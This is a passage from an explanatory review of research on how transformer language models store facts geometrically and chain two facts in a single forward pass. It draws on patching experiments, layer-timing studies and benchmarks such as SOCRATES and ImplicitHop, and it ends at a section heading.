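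Lack of room for a lookup table doesn't explain the layout either, since at a width of around 400, a lookup can hold roughly 400², or 160,000, pairs, which is more than the large graphs require. In a direct test on small graphs, the researchers froze the entity vectors and kept the rest of the training the same. The networks still memorised every edge, but as a lookup rather than the layout they built when the vectors were trainable.

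The lookup is also no harder to find than the geometric layout. In a wide network, gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error) found the lookup in two steps on the small graphs. The geometric layout took 100 to 200 steps to appear.

The last candidate explanation is that training favors the more compact solution. A lookup needs about |E| log |V| bits for |E| edges and |V| entities. A layout in m dimensions, with Δ distinguishable positions along each, needs about |V| m log Δ bits. A path-star or a simple ring has almost equal numbers of edges and entities, and the layout saves at most about a factor of two. A layout might save much more in dense graphs, which have far more edges than entities, but the effect does not depend on such savings.

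These tests rule out simple versions of the four explanations, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open that a subtler measure of simplicity could explain the layout. They found a strong tendency towards a geometric solution, which the developer's choice of training settings can reverse. On a ring of 15 entities, small initial vectors gave a geometric solution even without regularisation (techniques for keeping a model simple). Large initial vectors combined with a low learning rate gave a pure lookup, but a higher learning rate or stronger regularisation brought the geometry back.

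### What the Node2Vec analysis settles

To study the layout without competition from a lookup, the researchers turned to a simplified version of Node2Vec, a method for placing the points of a graph in space. It has no layers between the entity vectors and the output, so the score of a pair is just their dot product. Stack the entity vectors into a matrix V. Each training step changes it by

ΔV = η C V, where C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ

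Here η is the learning rate, T contains the true neighbour probabilities, and P contains the model's current predictions. At first the vectors are nearly perpendicular, so for each entity the model mostly predicts that same entity, and C is approximately the negative of the Laplacian. Multiplying by this matrix shrinks every pattern in V except the uniform one, and shrinks patterns that differ sharply between neighbours fastest.

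As the vectors become less perpendicular, the predictions change and the shrinking slows. The shrinking stops first for the smooth patterns, such as the gradual slope from A to E in the five-entity chain, so these patterns remain in V. This preference for a few smooth eigenvectors is called spectral bias. Earlier explanations relied on narrow vectors, regularisation or training on multi-step neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used none of these. Their vectors had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of entities, but the model used only two on a ring and a 4 × 4 grid.

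The analysis shows how training on neighbours alone can produce a map, but it is not a full proof because it assumes, based on observation, that the eigenvectors stay the same throughout training. With enough training, the vectors may also collapse onto the uniform pattern, so training may have to stop early to keep the map.

It also does not explain why a transformer forms a layout rather than a lookup, since this version of Node2Vec cannot form an ordinary lookup. Node2Vec's maps are tidier than the transformer's, and the researchers conjecture that transformers mix the same spectral bias with some associative memory. Part of the untidiness comes instead from a zigzag pattern in some models, where neighbours sit far apart along certain directions while entities two steps away sit close together. This pattern helps the model avoid predicting the entity it was just given, and adding edges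 from each entity to itself largely removed it.

### Facts with named relations

Geometric storage can also work for facts in the usual form of subject, relation and object. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations each, and drew the answers at random. Each subject's vector came to resemble a sum of the vectors for its answers, and the MLP layer picked out the answer for the relation in the prompt. The researchers then wrote new random facts into the subject vectors and got substantial accuracy without retraining the network, because the MLP had learned to select answers rather than store them.

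With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall when the model could learn the entity vectors, compared with 512 when the vectors stayed random. The layout here is "geometric" in a narrower sense than in the path-star experiment, because a subject's vector contains the subject's own answers but not necessarily those of entities two steps away.

For chains of random facts, Ravfogel and colleagues found no compact equivalent of the path-star solution. With R relations, a subject has R^k possible answers to k-hop questions, or 1,000 for ten relations and three hops. To answer in one forward pass, their constructions need either vectors large enough to hold all those answers or a very wide MLP that looks up one fact after another. They also prove a lower bound showing that most of this size is unavoidable. Random facts lack a pattern, like the arms of a path-star graph, that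 the layout could capture.

The researchers also looked for this structure in existing language models. They fitted a linear map from a subject's internal vector to the output vector for the answer, then tested it on other subjects. On Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the correct answer ranked first in 53% to 55% of cases across three models, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 14% to 18%. This fits the theory, but the correlation does not show whether the models use the layout to connect facts.

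### Layouts learned from ordinary text

The closest parallel in natural language comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Language models place the months on a circle, historical years along a curve and cities in positions from which one can read off latitude and longitude. The researchers trace these shapes to how often words appear near each other. For two words i and j, the relevant quantity is roughly

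M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is how often they occur together and P_i P_j is how often they would by chance. For months, this value depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. The researchers prove that the leading eigenvectors of such a matrix form a circle in simple word-embedding models, and they found the same shape inside large language models.

They then removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. The circle survived in vectors of moderate size because many other words vary with the time of year. A word such as "snow" can still link December to January if it appears near each of them in separate sentences. So a layout learned from ordinary text can relate entities that never appeared together in training.

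This does not solve the puzzle of the path-star graph, because the graph's edges are arbitrary and none follows from the others, whereas text about the months is full of repeated patterns. A model that places the months in a circle may also still be unable to combine facts about Stevie Wonder. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to musical chords and celestial objects, but only suggests that it might describe the internal vectors of large language models.

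Noroozizadeh and colleagues regard extending their findings to natural language as far from straightforward. In their experiments, each entity is a single token and each fact is a bare pair, but names in real text often span several tokens and a fact can be worded in many ways. They also tested only small and medium-sized models without large-scale pretraining.

### False associations

A layout can also suggest links that do not exist. In the five-entity chain, A and C have no direct link, but their vectors are closer together than those of A and D. If the model has too few dimensions to distinguish entities one link apart from entities two links apart, it may answer C when asked what is next to A.

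Ravfogel and colleagues produced errors of this general kind by giving their models too few dimensions. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct answers about the right subject but for the wrong relation. Asked for Stevie Wonder's mother, such a model might name his birthplace. If the errors were random, only 0.37% would be of this type. At a similar overall accuracy, these mistakes made up 39% of errors in models with frozen random vectors, compared with 84%, so the pattern of mistakes may help to distinguish the two kinds of memory. The researchers note that the errors resemble hallucinations in language models, but did not test for a connection.

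Human memory makes comparable mistakes. In a classic experiment, people study a list of related words and later "remember" a related word that was not on it. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) imitated this test by storing items as ordinary pretrained embeddings and retrieving them by similarity. The false recognition rate was 0.583, compared with about 0.55 in people. The embeddings were stored outside a transformer's weights, so the result illustrates the risk but is not evidence about facts stored in those weights.

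Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric storage also makes facts harder to edit or delete. In an ideal lookup table, you can remove a pair by subtracting its term from W, but in a geometric layout, moving E away from D also changes E's position relative to A, B and C.

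## How one forward pass chains two facts

The standard account of how a model gets from "Superstition" to Lula in one forward pass extends the account of single-fact recall:

1. In the early layers, the model resolves the bridge entity at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". The vector at "Superstition" now represents Stevie Wonder as well as the song.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Stevie Wonder to the last position, "is".
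3. In the later layers, the model looks up the fact about his mother and produces "Lula".

Biran and colleagues proposed this account for large pretrained models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examined a model that switches from the first lookup to the second at layer 5.

If the account is right, "Stevie Wonder" should be readable at the end of the phrase before "Lula" is readable at the end of the prompt. Changing the model's representation of Stevie Wonder should also change its answer. Most experiments have tested what is readable rather than what the model uses.

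### How often the bridge entity is readable

Yang and colleagues built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", and ran them on three sizes of Llama 2. They used the logit lens to check whether the bridge entity became more readable when they changed the prompt to describe it. For example, they changed "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether "Stevie Wonder" became more readable. Across all the prompts, such changes made the bridge entity more readable in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, at the best layer for each. Chance would give 50%.

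This result could come from a loose association between a song and its singer. A stricter test kept the song and changed the relation, for example from "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'". The figures were 63% for the smallest model and 76% for the largest.

Larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity but no better at using it. The test of use, which nudged the internal vector towards "Stevie Wonder", succeeded in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest.

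They also counted how often a prompt passed both the recall test and the use test. In the smallest model this reached 46%, compared with 25% if each test were a coin toss. However, 71% of 64% is about 45%, so the combined figure is roughly what one would expect if the two results were independent.

The results varied widely by question type. When a prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the country became more readable in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and the nudge worked in 82% to 89%. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 question types passed both tests more than 64% of the time.

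With the logit lens, recall in the smallest model peaked at the very top of the network, which would leave no layers for a second lookup. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, which works better on vectors from early layers, and found the bridge entity much lower in the network. In five models with 32 to 40 layers, on questions the models answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at the end of the phrase between layers 5 and 9 on average. The answer did so at the last position between layers 13 and 17. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the averages were 27 and 31.

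Biran and colleagues also tried to exclude shortcuts by dropping questions the model could answer from only part of the prompt. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" if the model still said "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out the song or the word "performer". This removes the most obvious shortcuts, but a model may still have learned the whole combination from its training text.

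To test for the transfer between positions, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the end of the phrase, seven layers at a time. They also checked whether the bridge entity was readable at the last position or in what the layers added there. At least one of these three tests detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correct answers, but also in 71% to 95% of failures. Two of the tests measure only readability, so the combined figure does not show how often the model used the bridge entity.

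A readable intermediate result is also a poor guide to accuracy. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) used the logit lens to look for intermediate results in a small Llama 3 model. They were readable in some tasks and not in others, and how compositional the processing looked was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could recover the right option from a model's internal vectors more reliably on two factual benchmarks than on two reasoning benchmarks. They did no patching and draw no causal conclusions, so their results do not help determine how a model chains two facts.

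### Swapping Texas for California

A more direct test is to replace the bridge entity inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the bridge entity is Texas.

The researchers first needed internal units they could interpret, since a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. They trained a 30-million-feature substitute for the model's MLP layers. Many of these features respond to a single recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others and drew the result as an attribution graph. They grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

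In the graph for this prompt, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin runs alongside. The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested its predictions in Claude itself:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals.
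- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give completions that were not capitals.

The model therefore seems to work out which state the question is about separately from what kind of answer it requires.

For the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model must be able to use its representation of the state to find the capital, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced this answer.

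The swap does not measure how much the Texas route contributes in an ordinary run, when the shortcut is also active. The researchers pushed some features far from their normal values, and sometimes had to push harder when the replacement was not a US state. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The Dallas case is therefore good evidence that a model can chain two facts this way, but it does not show how often models do so.

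Similar swaps can redirect answers in models that process images. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), changing only the country-related parts of the internal vectors made a model shown the Canadian flag answer "Athens, Attica" instead of "Ottawa, Ontario". Replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed an airport code from "CPH" to "SIN", but the correct code for Jamaica was "KIN", so the swapped country affected the answer without fully determining it.

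### When the bridge entity comes too late

A model may correctly name Stevie Wonder as the singer of "Superstition" and Lula as his mother, but still fail to name Lula when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Biran and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model identifies the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, too late. A forward pass never returns to lower layers, so if the model identifies him above the layers that store the fact about his mother, it can no longer look that fact up.

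The direct question "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" avoids this problem because the name is in the input, so the lookup can begin in the lowest layers. The hypothesis explains how a model can know both facts and still be unable to combine them. Under this hypothesis, the model can still succeed if it also holds the fact in higher layers. Hochman and colleagues found that a second, deeper set of layers could often produce the answer to a single-fact question.

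The timing in failed questions somewhat supports the hypothesis. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable on average at layer 11.9 in failures and layer 8.9 in successes. Three of the other five models showed a smaller delay in failures, of 0.2 to 2.1 layers. In the remaining two, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in failures.

The transfer to the last position also seemed to come earlier in failures. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers first detected it at layer 10.2 on average in successful runs, after the bridge entity had become readable, but at layer 7.5 in failures, long before. This suggests that the last position sometimes draws on "Superstition" while the "Superstition" position still represents only a song. Some of the difference may come from a looser test for failures, where any change in the generated text after blocking attention counted as a transfer.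 For correct answers, it counted only if the model lost the right answer.

#### Back-patching

To test the hypothesis, Biran and colleagues ran a question the model had answered incorrectly and saved the vector at one position in a higher layer. They then ran the same question again, pasted that vector into the same position in a lower layer and let the model continue. If the vector already represents Stevie Wonder, the layers that can retrieve his mother can now use it to do so. This method, called back-patching, needs no training and no knowledge of the bridge entity.

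Across six models, back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of failures at the end of the phrase and 36% to 62% at the last position. The last position gave slightly better results in all four Llama models, which suggests that many failures happen after the bridge entity has formed.

These figures are best seen as an upper limit on what the method could do for a user. The researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and the researchers did not know in advance which would work. By the same standard, back-patching kept 100% of the answers that were already correct, which means only that at least one pair preserved each answer. Biran and colleagues say that the method is not yet practical and that chain of thought would be far more effective.

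Back-patching can also succeed for more than one reason. Pasting a vector into a lower layer gives the model extra processing, which might let it finish resolving the bridge entity, retrieve the second fact, or strengthen a partly recalled answer. Success shows that the model had enough knowledge to answer and that more layers would sometimes have helped, but it doesn't show that the model originally failed because it resolved the bridge entity too late.

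#### Supplying the bridge entity at different layers

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) varied the timing more directly, using two unedited models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Shi first recorded the vector for a bridge entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". Shi then gave the model a two-hop question about the head of state of a person's country and replaced the vector at the end of the phrase describing the country with the recorded one, repeating the test at different layers.

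Pasting a vector containing the bridge entity into layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5, or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the entity in the question gave 22–34%, so the patch recovered most of the possible gain. Pasting the vector into late layers did not work. The vector contained nothing about the question, so the difference depended on which layer received the entity.

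The result fits the "too late" hypothesis but does not show what has ended by the late layers. Biran and colleagues emphasise that higher layers may not store the second fact. Shi's explanation is that the model starts transferring information from the bridge entity's position in the middle layers, so if the entity is resolved after that, part of the transfer happens without it. In that case, the higher layers may still store the second fact, but the transfer to the last position has already succeeded or failed. Both problems could occur in the same model.

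Some failures come from resolving the bridge entity, but many others remain after someone has supplied it. On a separate set of questions, three unedited models were right 57% to 68% of the time when Shi pasted in the entity at a suitable layer. They were right 43% to 51% of the time when they chained their own facts, though these questions had different bridge entities.

### Answers that become readable before the bridge

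Liu and colleagues challenge the idea that models resolve a chain one hop at a time, with later hops in higher layers. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. A three-hop question might ask where the mother of a song's singer was born. They used Patchscopes to find the lowest layer at which each entity in the chain became readable, both at the end of the subject's name and at the last position.

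The averages for four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly show the problem for the standard account:

| Entity | First readable at the subject (layer) | First readable at the last position (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| First bridge entity | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| Second bridge entity | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Third bridge entity | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Answer | 4.6 | 4.2 |

At the last position, entities become readable in the reverse of their order in the chain. The answer also becomes readable there at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity does at the subject, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion.

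Among individual questions in which both entities were readable, the answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. The two-hop averages show the opposite order, with the bridge entity at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1.

The inversion is less clear in GPT-J. On its four-hop questions, the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.4, and the answer became readable at the last position at layer 9.5. In Llama 3 the inversion is only 1.4 layers, and its size depends on how unreliable Patchscopes outputs are handled. Given vectors from the lowest layers, Patchscopes can produce common names more or less at random, and a country named by chance may be the answer. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing the 90% of outputs least similar to the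 question. The gap shrank to 0.2 layers when they applied this filter to the whole dataset and to 0.8 layers when they applied it to each question separately. The inversion remained, but a gap of 0.2 layers is weak evidence about the order of computation.

#### Several routes to one answer

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model does not follow a single chain. In the lower layers it recalls many things that the prompt makes likely, and attention in the higher layers then picks out what is relevant to the answer. They write the probability of the answer e_n for a prompt x as a sum over possible routes π:

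P(e_n | x) = Σ_π P(π | x) P(e_n | π, x)

A model can reach the answer by two routes, one through every bridge entity and one directly from the words of the prompt. Given "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it might identify Stevie Wonder and then look up his mother, while the combination of "mother" and "Superstition" also makes "Lula" slightly more likely from the earliest layers. The model is using a shortcut when the direct route contributes more to the final choice. Even when it contributes less, the direct route could make the answer readable in early layers.

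Liu and colleagues tested whether the early signal at the end of the prompt affects the answer. They ran each question normally and again with noise added to the subject's embedding, then pasted single vectors from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

The clearest inversion and the strongest evidence that a model uses the early answer come from different models. Llama 3 8B has the clearest inversion, but disturbing its lower layers at the last few positions, where the early answer appears, had much less effect than disturbing them at the subject's position. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few positions had the larger effect, and this effect grew with the number of hops. However, the answer in GPT-J does not precede the first bridge entity on four-hop questions.

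The GPT-J result also does not show that the model uses an early copy of the answer. The pasted vector differs from the original in everything that depends on the subject, including the subject's name if attention has already carried it there. Losing any of this information could lower the probability of the right answer.

#### Where the accounts conflict

Layer-order inversion contradicts the strict version of the standard account, in which each entity must become readable before the next one in the chain, but it is consistent with the evidence that models use bridge entities. The California swap shows that changing the state changes the answer, which could be true even if "Austin" becomes readable before the model has resolved Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut in the model's processing of the same prompt, which could produce an early trace of "Austin" while the Texas route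 still contributes to the answer.

Biran and colleagues' two-hop data do not always follow a strict order. In three of their six models, when the model answered correctly, the answer became readable at the last position slightly before the bridge entity became readable there. This can still be consistent with the standard account. If the model has identified Stevie Wonder at "Superstition" and retrieved facts about him there, attention can carry "Lula" straight to the last position, which never has to represent Stevie Wonder.

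The accounts differ more in how they explain failures. Liu and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B and GPT-J knew every fact in a chain but gave the wrong answer, later entities in the chain were harder to read from the lower layers than in successful runs. In the higher layers, the right answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities. They conclude that the model recalls too little of the relevant knowledge or fails to select it. On this view, back-patching works because it strengthens weak early recall of the answer, whereas Biran and colleagues believe it gives the model another chance at a lookup it had missed.

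Both explanations are compatible with the back-patching results. Shi's test suggests that the bridge entity itself plays a role, since supplying it was enough to recover most of the possible gain, provided it arrived early. But all of Shi's questions had two hops, and inversion is most common on four-hop chains. Liu and colleagues did not replace individual bridge entities in those longer chains, so their results do not show whether Llama 3 8B needs each one to reach the answer.

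## How often models chain real-world facts without a shortcut

Swapping Texas for California shows that a model can chain two facts, but the researchers chose that prompt because their method worked on it. To learn how often models chain facts, researchers ask many two-hop questions and count the correct answers. The count is a good measure of chaining only if the model can't get the answers right in other ways.

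### Right answers that skip the bridge entity

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of prompting a model for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is an American actress, so many documents contain both her name and "United States". A model could learn to associate the two without knowing when she was born or where any Games took place.

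A model can also answer correctly by guessing the most frequent answer. For example, when given "The native language of the director of" followed by the title of an obscure film, a model with no information about the film can answer "English" and will often be right, even if the title and the word "English" never appeared together in training.

Sometimes a question's wording includes the answer. For example, a model asked for the home city of the publisher of the *Chicago Tribune* can copy "Chicago" from the newspaper's name.

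To test whether a model chains facts, researchers can first remove the questions it might answer through a shortcut. Finding the bridge entity inside the model isn't enough to show chaining, because the entity can be readable there even if the model doesn't use it to answer.

### Latent composability

Wrong answers need sorting too. If a model doesn't know who sings "Superstition", it will probably fail to name the singer's mother, but this tells us nothing about its ability to combine facts. Latent composability leaves such cases out. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly, without writing out any steps, among those for which it knows both single facts:

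latent composability = (both facts known and two-hop answer correct) / (both facts known)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 two-hop questions:

| Type of question (invented data) | Questions | Correct two-hop answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts known, subject and answer seen together in training | 150 | 135 |
| Both facts known, subject and answer never seen together | 450 | 105 |
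| At least one fact unknown | 400 | 20 |

The model answers 260 of the 1,000 questions correctly, or 26%. It can recall both facts for 600 questions and answers 240 of those correctly, so its latent composability is 40%. Excluding the pairs that appeared together lowers this to 105/450, or about 23%. The 20 correct answers in the last row can't come from chaining two facts the model can recall, so they give a rough idea of how often it guesses or uses a shortcut.

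The measured rate of chaining depends on how one decides that a model "knows" a fact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that one correct answer to a single-fact question does not show that the model can recall the fact reliably, especially as part of a chain. Suppose a model recalls each of its "known" facts only 90% of the time. If lapses on the two facts are independent, it will recall both only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so even a model that chains facts perfectly would appear to fail 19% of the time. *Composition Collapse* therefore counts a failure as a composition failure only after the model has passed two checks on the single facts.

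Scores for different models are also not quite comparable. A model that stores more facts is scored on more questions, and the extra questions probably involve more obscure facts.

### The compositionality gap and model size

Press and colleagues introduced an earlier version of this measure in 2023, called the compositionality gap. Among two-hop questions for which a model answers both single-fact questions correctly, the gap is the share it gets wrong. In the invented example, the gap is 60%, because the model gets the other 40% right. According to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), Press and colleagues found that the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

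Larger models can answer more two-hop questions even if the gap persists. Suppose a larger model knew both facts for 900 of the 1,000 invented questions and answered 360 of those 900 correctly. It would answer 120 more questions correctly than the smaller model because it knows more facts, but it would be no better at combining them, since 360/900 is still 40%.

Later measurements show some improvement with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* measured the gap over four tasks with 100 examples each. It fell from 72% to 39% between the Llama 3 models with 1 and 405 billion parameters, and from 74% to 49% between the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 32 billion. However, it did not fall between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The gap also varied widely by task, from 20% to 100% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

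Larger models also memorise more pairs of entities, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean better composition. If a memorised pair links a question's subject to its answer, the model can get right a question it would otherwise fail. Karmim and colleagues cite work suggesting that scaling can make latent composition worse by favouring such shortcuts. To tell better composition from memorisation, researchers need questions without the likely shortcuts.

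### What SOCRATES measured

In work first posted in 2024, Yang and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose called SOCRATES (loosely short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"). They chose the relations and facts to avoid shortcuts, and excluded every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or from a partial match in the wording.

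The first filter is only approximate for most commercial models, because their developers don't disclose their training data. It also covers only direct co-occurrence. A model might still connect an actress to the United States through other American actors, even if no document mentioned her and the country together, just as "snow" can link December to January. The filter for guesses may catch some of these cases, but indirect associations are harder to rule out than memorised pairs.

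The best models reached about 80% latent composability when the bridge entity was a country, but about 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. An average over the whole dataset would therefore depend mostly on how many questions of each type it contained.

The 80% result is good evidence that models combine some real facts internally, since the obvious shortcuts were gone. But a model can also store both facts and almost never combine them, as the 5% result shows.

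The models did much better when they could write out their reasoning, so misunderstanding the questions is unlikely to explain their failures. Yang and colleagues also found that the ability to chain facts without writing out the steps emerges during pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, so it doesn't depend entirely on the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

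Teaching a model invented facts excludes shortcuts more strictly, but models handle invented facts differently from real ones. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Experiments on invented facts therefore can't replace measurements on real facts.

### Newer models

The SOCRATES figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they may not reflect how well current models do. No SOCRATES scores appear to be available for models from 2025 or 2026. Two other tests cover newer models, but their controls for shortcuts are weaker or different.

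#### Questions nobody would write

Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, made shortcuts unlikely by choosing combinations of facts that hardly anyone would write down. One question was which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Another was who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer immediately.

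Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 46% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 17%. These scores rose to 60% and 31% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers add no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7%.

Always giving the most likely answer would score below 5%, so guessing explains little of the Gemini result. Greenblatt also notes that Claude Haiku 3.5 did very badly, even though it should be decent at guessing.

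Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned sometimes without the service returning the text. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a little under 10%.

He did not search training text for the pairs, and some of his questions seem to allow a shortcut. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union, West Virginia. An encyclopedia entry on the state may well give both its number and its motto. The questions about Tesla and rubidium are much less likely to have this problem.

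These figures are also shares of all questions, not measures of latent composability. The difference is negligible for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly. It could be larger for GPT-4, an older model that may not know some of the facts.

The gap between latent and written reasoning remained wide. Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the multi-hop questions right when it could reason in text. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31% of the two-hop questions and 7% of the three-hop ones in the same set, even with the counting.

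#### Chains from Wikidata

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures in *ImplicitHop*. They built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 30 relations such as director, founder and birth year. They tested three open-weight model families, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off. They scored each model only on chains for which it had correctly answered a separate question about each fact, so the score is a form of latent composability.

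The three models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three got 100%. The models could therefore follow a two-hop chain, but they had difficulty doing so with facts from their own weights.

Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain. They also removed chains in which a later entity appeared in the name of an earlier one, as with the *Chicago Tribune*. But two entities that Wikidata doesn't link can still often appear together in training text. In their example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", almost any short biography of Steven Spielberg gives his birth year, 1946, and mentions *Jaws*. The chains also run between popular entities, which are the most likely to appear together. The 37% to 64%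 range may therefore overestimate how often these models use the bridge entity.

Greenblatt's scores may instead understate how often models can combine facts, because many of his questions require an addition as well as two lookups, and a model that fails may have got the addition wrong. The two tests use different models and questions, so they don't give a single current rate. They suggest that latent composition of two real facts has become fairly common in some recent models but remains unreliable.

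### Why countries might be easier than years

Countries were already an easy case in the experiments on Llama 2, where a model almost always recalled the country from its national anthem. One possible reason is that a country is among the first things a model associates with a person or place. If early layers add "Spain" to the vector for a Spanish painter, plenty of layers remain for the second lookup. A birth year is one detail among many, and the model may retrieve it only after the prompt shows that it is needed, which may leave too few layers for the second lookup.

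Yang and colleagues found that models form an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on the kinds of question they compose well. This fits the explanation and suggests that part of the difficulty with years as bridge entities arises in the first hop. But this correlation doesn't show that representing the year earlier or more clearly would be enough for models to compose these questions well.

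Another possible reason is that models get more practice connecting facts through countries than through years. Writers often link something to a country's language, capital or president, but they rarely link someone's birth year to the host of that year's Olympics. In small models that Karmim and colleagues trained on invented biographies, two-hop accuracy reached 76% for people who had appeared in composed training examples and stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. The parallel is loose, because that practice concerned individual people, not types of bridge entity.

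Greenblatt's results count against a strong version of the practice explanation. Almost nobody writes about who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus rubidium's atomic number, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered many such questions. Eight of the ten three-hop questions he lists as correct pass through a year, while only one of the ten he lists as wrong contains a year built the same way. These samples are small, and the prompts make the task easier by supplying the "1900", so the model only has to find the last two digits. Even so, the 5% on SOCRATES looks more like a weakness of the models of its time than a permanent obstacle.

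Years may also need to be represented more precisely. Language models place historical years along a curve, so 1984 and 1985 have similar vectors. A small error in the vector for a year can lead to the wrong event, while a vector for Spain with a small error is probably still closer to Spain than to any other country. This is a conjecture that none of the experiments above tests.

The second fact changes along with the bridge entity, and may matter more. Facts about countries, such as their capitals, appear constantly in text, whereas facts about what happened in a given year are often rarer. A model might pass the single-fact test on both but recall the rarer fact less reliably when it has to chain them. When Greenblatt used facts he expected to be more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. That set also had fewer kinds of question, so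 prominence was not the only thing that changed. A cleaner comparison would use two questions with the same final answer, one that goes through a country and one that goes through a year.

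## How training produces the ability to compose facts

Researchers rarely know the full training text of a commercial model, so tests on such models can't show why they chain some facts and not others. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. These researchers know every training example and can choose which facts appear only individually and which also appear in combination.

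### Exposed and unexposed facts

Suppose a model learns four facts:

1. (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder)
2. (Sir Duke, singer, Stevie Wonder)
3. (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula)
4. (Stevie Wonder, birthplace, Saginaw)

The training data also contains one composed example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is Lula". This example combines facts 1 and 3, so they are exposed. Facts 2 and 4 appear only on their own, so they are unexposed. Papers usually call the two groups in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

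A fact can be exposed even if the model hasn't seen every combination that includes it. If training also included the birthplace of the singer of "Sir Duke", all four facts would be exposed, but the birthplace of the singer of "Superstition" would still be a new combination.

### Composition appears long after memorisation

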